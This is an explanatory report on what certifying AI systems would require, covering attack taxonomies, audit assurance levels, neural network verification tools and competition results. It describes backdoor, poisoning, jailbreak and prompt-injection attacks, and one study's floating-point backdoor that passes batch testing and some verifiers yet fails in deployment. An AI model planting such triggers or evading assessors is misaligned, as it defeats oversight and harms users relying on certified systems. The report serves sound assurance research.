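# What certifying AI trustworthiness would require: verification methods, defences against attacks, and their readiness

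## What an AI trustworthiness certificate claims and what could support it

An AI trustworthiness certificate is a formal statement by an independent body that an AI system has a stated property under stated conditions. Buyers and regulators have long relied on such statements for lifts, medical devices and aircraft software, but the science behind them is much less settled for systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. These systems can fail by accident when an input is unlike their training data, and attackers can make them fail by altering either the inputs or the training data. A certificate that ignores attacks therefore gives little assurance wherever someone could gain from a failure.

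No organisation can certify "trustworthiness" itself, because the word covers too much. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the concept is contested and "shaped by those with the power to define it". Some writers use the word to mean an attribute of the system, while others mean a user's perception of the system. A certificate can only address an attribute, and someone must first choose which one, such as resistance to altered images or equal error rates across groups of people.

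### The vocabulary of checking

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Several activities produce it. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need where they use it. A classifier can pass verification on a set of summer photographs and fail validation when people use it in snow. Usage varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, including a claim about how much computing power a company used in training.

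In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Conformity assessment checks whether a product meets requirements set by law or standards, and either the maker or a third party may carry it out. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system, process or organisation meets stated requirements, so a maker cannot certify its own product.

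A certificate can cover a product or an organisation. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) describes the product form. A certification authority specifies the property, the target (the software being certified) and a procedure for collecting evidence. An accredited laboratory then runs the procedure, and the results either support the certificate or do not. A certificate for an organisation covers its processes, such as who reviews training data, who can block a release and how staff handle incidents. Neither kind implies the other. For example, a company can follow every procedure and still ship a model that misreads signs.

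*Frontier AI Auditing* treats the whole company as the most important unit to audit, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company's risk. Developers keep many versions of a model, including custom variants for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the version an auditor sees may be the best-behaved. This argument is a good one for a regulator's purposes but less useful to the buyer of a single component, who needs a claim about that component.

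### What a complete certificate states

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act through physical hardware, lists what a claim must identify, including the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. It rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad because they omit variables that directly affect risk. A certificate that has to hold against attack also needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Anisetti and colleagues note that a conventional certificate can name a property and leave the method of checking to a separate document, whereas a claim of robustness has to specify how the testers craft their attacks. This matters because a model that withstands attacks crafted with one method may fail against attacks crafted with another.

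Six items follow from this. The table gives an example of each for a traffic-sign classifier, a program that identifies the type of sign in a camera image. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Too vague to check | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Robust" | The classifier returns the correct type, and goes on doing so under every alteration open to the attacker below |
| Threshold | "Highly accurate" | True of at least 99% of signs, at 95% statistical confidence |
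| Range of inputs | "Road scenes" | Sixty sign types of one country; daylight, no snow or fog; 5 to 40 metres away; signs undamaged and unmarked |
| Attacker | None named | Knows the model completely; can shift each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels; cannot touch the sign, the training data or the model |
| Model version | Product name | Model file and image-processing code, each identified by a cryptographic fingerprint |
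| Deployment conditions | "For use in vehicles" | Named camera at a stated height; no update without reassessment; braking never depends on the classifier alone |

The same claim fits on one line of mathematics. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution of sign images, y(x) the correct type for image x, and Δ the set of alterations open to the attacker. The certificate then asserts:

P( f(x + δ) = y(x) for every δ in Δ ) ≥ 0.99, with x drawn from D.

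Each symbol stands for a row of the table, and changing any of them changes the claim. Δ needs the closest reading because the certificate could be true of a classifier that a sticker on a stop sign defeats. The sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, which puts it outside Δ. D is the hardest to specify in practice, because nobody can draw a random sample of images from next year's roads.

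### What conventional software has and a learned model lacks

Certification of conventional safety-critical software, such as the code that controls a train's brakes, rests on written requirements, traceability, test coverage and controlled changes.

Ordinary software starts from written requirements, such as applying the brake within a set number of milliseconds if the speed exceeds the limit by a given margin. Nobody can write a rule that identifies a stop sign from pixels, so engineers train a model on examples, which stand in imperfectly for the requirement. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) use three overlapping circles to represent what the model has learned, what the data contain and what the real-world task requires. Conventional evaluation compares the model with the data. If a type of sign is missing from the data, it is usually missing from the test as well, and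 the score stays high.

Traceability links each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement, so reviewers can find code that serves no requirement. In a neural network, the counterpart of those lines is the weights, a large array of numbers that training adjusts together. Reviewers have no general way to identify which weights implement "recognise a stop sign", or to show that the rest do nothing unwanted.

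Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. It is close to meaningless for a typical neural network, which performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Testing one image executes nearly all of the code but doesn't show how the network will handle other images.

In conventional software, an engineer who edits one function can trace which requirements the edit affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a model on a few thousand new images, however, can change every weight, so evidence for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. The system can also change while its weights stay the same. For language models, *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can alter the standing instructions, the filters, the available tools or the rules that route requests between models. It calls the resulting error "configuration drift".

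Assessors can treat the code around the weights like any other software. For the learned part, Anisetti and colleagues propose to collect evidence separately on the training data, the training process and the finished model. They tried this on a malware detector, which spots malicious software from traces of its activity. The property to be certified was robustness against attacks on the running model. The training data passed because a tool that flags suspected poisoned samples found none. The training process failed because the code did not include adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with the correct labels. For the model itself, the procedure is to send attack samples to the detector and observe the results.

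This was a demonstration on one system, and its evidence varies widely in strength. "The training set contains no poisoned samples" is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks a property. A search that finds none supports the claim only as far as the search tool can detect samples that a clever attacker would hide. The presence of a training technique shows that the developers took a precaution, but not whether it worked.

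### A map of the attacks

The attacker row of a certificate needs a catalogue behind it. The usual choice is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort by type of system, by the stage of the life cycle at which an attack strikes, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Among its well-known cases are altered images that led vision systems to take stop signs for speed-limit signs. The main attacks during training are these:

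- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data in order to change what the model learns.
- In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, either through poisoned data or by altering the model itself.

Others strike the finished model in use:

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer (NIST's term for the attack is evasion).
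- A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- In prompt injection, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and these turn it against its user's intent.
- In extraction, an attacker uses the model's answers to recover training data or to reconstruct the model.

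Since June 2025, the publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so anyone citing attack classes by code number should check for a revision. The taxonomy does not recommend a tolerable level of risk, so the threshold row has to be filled from another source.

Protection against one of these attacks does not extend to related ones. A classifier could fully satisfy the traffic-sign certificate and still have a backdoor triggered by a small yellow square, because that certificate assumes untampered training data and unmarked signs.

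### Attempts to rank the evidence

Maghool and Ceravolo observe that AI verification has no shared equivalent of medicine's standard hierarchies of evidence, and they propose two ladders as a first attempt. The first covers internal validity, or whether a model's behaviour comes from its intended design. It rises from scores on a dataset (I1) through checks across the design process (I2) and formal proof or structural analysis (I3) to a combination of performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty measures (I4). The second covers external validity, or whether the behaviour carries over to other settings. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are simulation (E1), public benchmarks (E2), trials on realistic tasks (E3), tests that draw on the model's internals (E4) and continuous monitoring in use (E5). Maghool and Ceravolo place traditional systems at around I3 and E2, and generative systems,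 which produce text or images, at around I2 and E3.

The ladders were designed for bias, and their order doesn't work well for attacks. Monitoring ranks highest on the external ladder, but an untriggered backdoor leaves no trace in the operating record.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets limits on each kind of evidence instead of ranking them. Formal evidence is limited by how faithful its model and assumptions are, statistical evidence by the validity of the sampling, empirical evidence by how well the tests cover the scenarios, and operational evidence by the extent of exposure and reporting. The paper cautions that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, conservative use or chance, and it rejects merging these results into one score. This approach is sounder than a ranking for attacks, because a proof about the wrong model and a large test on the wrong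 inputs fail in different ways, and a ranking cannot settle which failure is worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is consistent with this approach. In its account of safety cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about safety to the evidence for it, the quality of a formal proof depends on sound reasoning, qualified tools and a match between the verified model and the implemented system.

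Other proposals grade the assessor's access and effort. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they still take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for some weeks, mostly through its public type of interface | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| 2 | Spend months, repeat a sample of internal evaluations, interview staff | That samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
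| 3 | Work for years with full access to models and decisions | That the monitoring equipment itself is honest | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Verify continuously, down to the hardware, against deliberate deception | Very little | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments, and the text calls level 4 infeasible at the time of writing. It estimates, with what it describes as high uncertainty, that costs range from $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the top level. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes access part of the grade. Its prototype rates every stage of the life cycle from 1 to 4, gives a 1 wherever inadequate access prevents a rating, and uses the lowest stage rating as the overall result. A developer therefore cannot make up for denying access to the training data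 with good test scores, as it could if the ratings were averaged.

### Three tests of readiness

The following sections use three tests to assess whether a method is good enough to support a signed certificate, because its position on a readiness scale does not show this. The tests are this report's own and do not come from any standard.

First, someone must be able to state the property precisely enough that the assessor can fill in all six rows before the work begins, and that two assessors looking at the same result agree on whether it satisfies them. "No change of up to 2 brightness levels alters the answer" meets this requirement, but "The model has no hidden objective" does not until someone defines what counts as a hidden objective.

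Second, the method needs known error rates: how often it passes a bad system and how often it fails a good one. For a program that proves properties of networks, the question is whether it is sound, meaning that every property it declares proven is true. In attack experiments, the testers may miss an attack that a better opponent would find. The chance of this is rarely known, least of all for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

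The error from sampling can be calculated. Suppose a dangerous system fails once in 100 trials on average and a safe one never fails. A run of 300 independent trials without a failure is then about 20 times likelier from the safe system, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the dangerous system fails once in a million trials, the same result is only 1.0003 times likelier from the safe system, and reaching a factor of 20 takes about three million trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the general limit for red-team evaluations, in which testers play the attacker. Above a calculable rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can certify a category of harm, and a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no passive benchmark of feasible size can certify the category, given a fixed scoring rule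 and roughly independent trials. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites against this limit and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Third, independent assessors must be able to apply the method, at a reasonable cost, to the version of the production system that customers use. Even a mathematically sound technique fails this requirement if only its inventors can run it, on a network far smaller than the one sold. Access is often the obstacle, because developers want to protect their trade secrets and assessors need to keep their tests hidden from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes one attempt to meet both needs. In a trial with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenMined's PySyft software ran evaluations inside protected hardware, but so far only on small systems outside production.

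## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Software can prove some properties of some trained networks, whereas testing can only produce a score. A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a precise statement about its behaviour, and returns a proof that the statement is true, an input for which it is false, or "unknown". A proof covers every input within the stated limits, including alterations no tester has thought of.

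The most studied statement is local robustness, which concerns small changes to one input. Let x* be an image, c its correct class and f_i(x) the score that the network gives to class i. The network answers with the class that has the highest score, so the verifier has to prove:

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x*. In the traffic-sign certificate from the previous section, ε is 2/255. Each proof covers one image, so the claim about 99% of signs is still inferred from a sample.

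Nobody can try every input in the box. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take five brightness levels, the number of combinations has more than 2,100 digits. An attack algorithm can search the box for a counterexample, which would disprove the property, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Verifiers therefore calculate a lower limit on the gap between f_c and the best competing score, valid for every input in the box. If that limit is above zero, the property holds.

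### Three ways to bound a network by hand

A typical network alternates two steps. It computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies an activation function to each sum. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A very small network shows how the methods differ:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

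At most one of the two terms is above zero, so y equals the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. Suppose a certificate requires y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, replaces every number in the network with a range. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. Adding these ranges gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 2, which is true but too weak for the certificate. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. The method cannot rule this out because it stores a separate range for each term and does not record that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, this loss of precision recurs at each layer, and the ranges can grow until they are useless.

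Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every x.

Linear relaxation gets the same answer without a split. It bounds each ReLU by straight lines that still contain x. For an input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it:

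αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

Relaxation can also give a bound that is too loose. For y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range of x, the true maximum is again 1, but the lines above prove only y ≤ 1.125, even with the best slope (α = 0.75). Splitting once on the sign of x + 0.5 makes the bound exact. Where x + 0.5 is negative, both terms are 0. Where it is positive, the first term is exactly x + 0.5, and the lower line with α = 1 gives y ≤ 1.

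### Exact answers and their price

Branch-and-bound repeats this combination of relaxing and splitting. The verifier computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the sign at one ReLU, and bounds each half. It discards the parts it has proven and keeps splitting the rest until nothing is left or it finds a real counterexample. Once the sign at every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function that a standard solver can handle exactly. The method is therefore complete, meaning that, given enough time, it settles every property as true or false. However, a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 sign patterns, so the method is practical only if good bounds rule out nearly all of them early.

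The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, is built this way. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α part tunes the slopes of the relaxation, and the β part feeds the sign choices made by splitting back into the bounds. Both run on graphics processors, which handle many subproblems at once. The choice of what to split also affects the speed. Davis and five co-authors (2026) added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou. Lookahead tries out candidate splits before committing to one, and it made both verifiers consistently faster.

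Two older families of solver can also give exact answers. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU with a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If z is the input to the ReLU and a its output, the constraints are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. Letting d take values in between turns the constraints into the linear relaxation above, so the exact problem is hard only because each switch d must be either 0 or 1. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use logical deduction to search through sign patterns. When a partial pattern leads to a contradiction, the solver records the reason and never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, which placed second in the 2025 competition, combines this technique with bounds on the network.

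No exact verification method can be fast on every ReLU network unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong, because verification problems can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "A or not-B or C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The condition "A or not-B or C" fails only if A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, and ReLU(B − A − C) equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other true-or-false choice. The network adds up one such ReLU per condition, and the total is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. To rule out fractional inputs, the network also adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0.

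A verifier that answered every such question quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general algorithm. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Problems with both features are called NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, so tools may still do well on the networks people build, but finding out how well requires running them.

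### What the competitions measured

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, and in 2025 the teams had to finalise their settings before the final test sets became public.

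A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a working counterexample. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, which gives small and large benchmarks equal weight.

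Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track. Sixteen qualified, and another nine formed the extended track. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points. It settled 2,575 instances, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. NeuralSAT settled 2,437.

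The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 instances (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, to write it in two months. Comparing the two years' totals does not measure progress, because the instances differ.

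A verifier may not settle 94% of the problems an assessor brings to it, because the people who propose benchmarks include the tools' developers, and they choose tasks at a difficulty that distinguishes the tools. For two image benchmarks, they removed every case that a basic relaxation could prove. An entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then a linear relaxation but never splits, gives a better idea of what the advanced techniques add. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Some of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Counterexamples are therefore fairly easy to find, and most of the effort goes into the proofs a certificate would need.

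Verification has become much faster on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified its ten properties, single instances took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Assessors also no longer need the inventors' help to run these checks. MATLAB, a standard engineering package, has supported the verification tool α,β-CROWN since its R2026a release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* takes users through the process.

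### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters in a network, meaning the values adjusted during training, is by itself a poor guide to whether verifiers can handle it. The benchmarks in the two competition reports show why.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice obeys a rule throughout a region of flight states |
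| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same if each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The class stays the same under small pixel changes |
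| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The class stays the same if one, several or all pixel values change |

When a network has only two or five inputs, a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces and bound the output on each, even if the network is large. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances on the image generators. Dividing the input space is infeasible with thousands of inputs, so the tool has to split on ReLUs instead. It settled 160 of 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, even though they are much smaller than the largest generator.

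The width of the box matters as much. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but its 18 instances start with changes to a single pixel. A claim that a tool "verified VGG-16" is incomplete unless it specifies how many pixels could change, and by how much.

Small boxes also limit what a proof can establish about the physical world. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, which is more realistic than changing pixels independently. Some of its instances allow a movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark feeds a digit classifier with images from a generator, so that the verifier can cover slanted handwriting as a whole. The proof applies to the slanted digits that this generator can produce, and ordinary testing is needed to check whether those resemble real handwriting. Nobody has yet defined the set of all plausible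 stickers on a stop sign as a region that a verifier could search.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Certified training, unlike ordinary training, aims to produce a network that is easier to prove things about. In its basic form, the training program computes interval bounds for a box around every training image and penalises the network for the worst score within those bounds, instead of its score on the image itself. This pushes the network towards weights for which even crude bounds are tight. Used alone, the method tends to reduce accuracy a lot, so newer versions such as MTL-IBP combine the interval penalty with ordinary adversarial training.

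Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Certified" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN found a proof within 1,000 seconds.

| Data and ε | Network | Correct without attack | Certified | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
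| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinarily trained classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks trained to be provably robust at ε = 2/255 are around ten percentage points less accurate on unattacked images, and those trained for 8/255 are more than thirty points less accurate. If attacks are rare, a certified network may make more mistakes overall than an ordinary one.

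It is also unknown whether the wide or the standard network in the first two rows is more robust, because either network may or may not be robust on its unsettled images. The true robust share lies between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one, so the wide network could be more robust despite its lower certified share. The wide network's unsettled images alone took about 400 hours of computing. The 2026 competition included 60 instances from these six networks, with the slow ones deliberately over-represented, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

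The traffic-sign certificate required 99% at ε = 2/255. Road signs are easier to tell apart than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so the 66% in the table doesn't predict the result for road signs. But it suggests that a certificate writer who sets a threshold before looking for a network that provably meets it probably won't find one.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A network that steers a vehicle acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next measurement. Proving that it responds sensibly to one measurement therefore does not show that the vehicle stays safe. Closed-loop verification examines the network together with the physical system it controls, called the plant, which is described by a set of differential equations.

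The calculation tracks sets of states forward in time, starting with all the permitted initial states. At each step, it bounds the commands that the network could give, then uses the equations to compute a region containing every state the plant could reach by the next control step. This region is the starting set for the next round. If no region touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period examined. However, each region is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next round. After enough steps, the computed region can overlap an unsafe zone that the real system would never enter.

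*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly comparison of tools for this task. Four tools took part in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. In one benchmark, a car follows another at about 30 metres per second, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres, when the car in front brakes. The verifier has to show that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed. The controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, acts every tenth of a second, so the proof has to track the regions of possible states through 50 decisions. In another benchmark, a network with a single layer of 500 neurons steers a simple model of a car from a starting area five centimetres wide.

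These networks are tiny, and the proof covers only five seconds of driving. It also depends on equations for the cars that leave out worn tyres and wet roads. A smaller mismatch is that Immrax treats the controller as acting continuously, while the benchmarks specify one that acts at fixed intervals, so strictly it analyses a different system.

Engineers can avoid the step-by-step calculation by training a second network, a mathematical safety certificate, that marks out a set of states. A verifier must then prove that every marked state is safe and that the system always moves from a marked state to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The VNN-COMP benchmark for this method, cersyve, covers control problems with two to six state variables. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and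 six counterexamples. This kind of proof is more attractive for certifying a system because it has no time limit, but it has been shown only for systems with a handful of variables.

### Transformers and the distance to a language model

Language models, and many recent vision models, are transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, compares parts of the input with one another by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. This is harder to bound than a ReLU, which has a single input. Suppose that p and q both lie in [−1, 1]. Two flat surfaces lie below their product everywhere in that range:

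pq ≥ p + q − 1 and pq ≥ −p − q − 1.

Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound. The best weight depends on what the rest of the network does with the product, so a verifier can tune it for the property being checked, much as α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes for a ReLU. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) develops two adjustable bounds of this kind for self-attention. One averages bounds from earlier work, and the other takes tangents to quadratic curves. Both beat a fixed bound that researchers had regarded as optimal by one measure, and they proved robustness in many cases where existing methods had failed. The advantage grew with the depth of the network, which is encouraging because bounds usually become much looser as depth increases.

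Verification is still far from handling large language models. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their proposers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger, and several openly published models exceed that size.

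Faster computers would not close the gap, because there is no agreed formula for a property such as "the model never helps anyone to build a weapon". Text also has no natural counterpart to the small shift in brightness, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes its earlier output as input, so proving something about a whole answer would also involve the growing regions of closed-loop verification.

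A competition benchmark called safeNLP shows what is feasible with text today. It takes sentences such as medical questions and generates variants with changed characters, changed words and full rewordings. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 values. Verifiers must then prove that a small classifier, with 128 neurons in its hidden layer, gives the right answer throughout the smallest box containing the variants of each sentence. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a rewording that was not generated may fall outside the box, where nothing is guaranteed. The benchmark's creators suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. A certificate could then cover the filter but not the language model behind it.

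## Whether a proof still holds for the deployed system

A verifier proves something about a mathematical function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. But customers run a program that uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest.

### Rounding and the order of operations

The usual 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that it has room only for even ones. The sum 2^53 + 1 therefore rounds back to 2^53, and a computer that works from left to right gets:

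2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0.

If the computer subtracts first, it gets:

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

A neural network computes many long sums, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. When many processing units share a sum, the order can change between runs. *TAO*, a protocol for checking neural network computations, allows for the differences this causes by accepting results within a tolerance. According to *TAO* (2025), some systems remove the variation altogether, but this makes them considerably slower and takes a lot of engineering effort.

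*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. Careful verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, a verifier that adds first gets bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both possible answers, 0 and 1. But a verifier that subtracts first never has to round, so it gets exactly 1. That is correct for real numbers but misses the 0 that the deployed program may return. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help, because it would still be calculating the real-number answer.

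An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this. Szász and his co-authors took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that compute a sum of this kind. The result depends on the machine rather than the image, and it determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. With the same graphics processor and library, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. An assessor who tested it in batches would approve it, yet it would misclassify nearly every image from a camera that sends them one at a time.

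They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest of three triggers based on the order of operations, and four detected the intermediate one. None detected the hardest, or a separate trigger based on numerical precision. The hardest trigger never fired in the eight environments they tried, so that failure is so far theoretical. The precision trigger did fire, and it requires only that a network verified at 64-bit precision be run at 32-bit.

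The gap is much less worrying when nobody has tampered with the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched three ordinary image classifiers for test images that a certifier had declared robust but that the running program classified differently after a permitted change. The search found none at the usual sizes of change, and found some only at sizes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. A buyer who trusts the supplier can therefore mostly ignore rounding in networks like these, but a certificate meant to hold against a dishonest supplier must specify the numerical format, library, hardware and batch size.

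### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs of their own. The VNN-COMP competition gives some idea of how often they are wrong. In 2025, its organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed when they replayed them on another, because of rounding. They had not noticed this in earlier years, so they scored the tools under two rules. One accepted a counterexample only if the replay violated the property exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report these numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

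| Tool | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer doesn't claim that it proves anything, calling its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the totals do not show whether its errors came from that mode. The other tools' developers claim real proofs.

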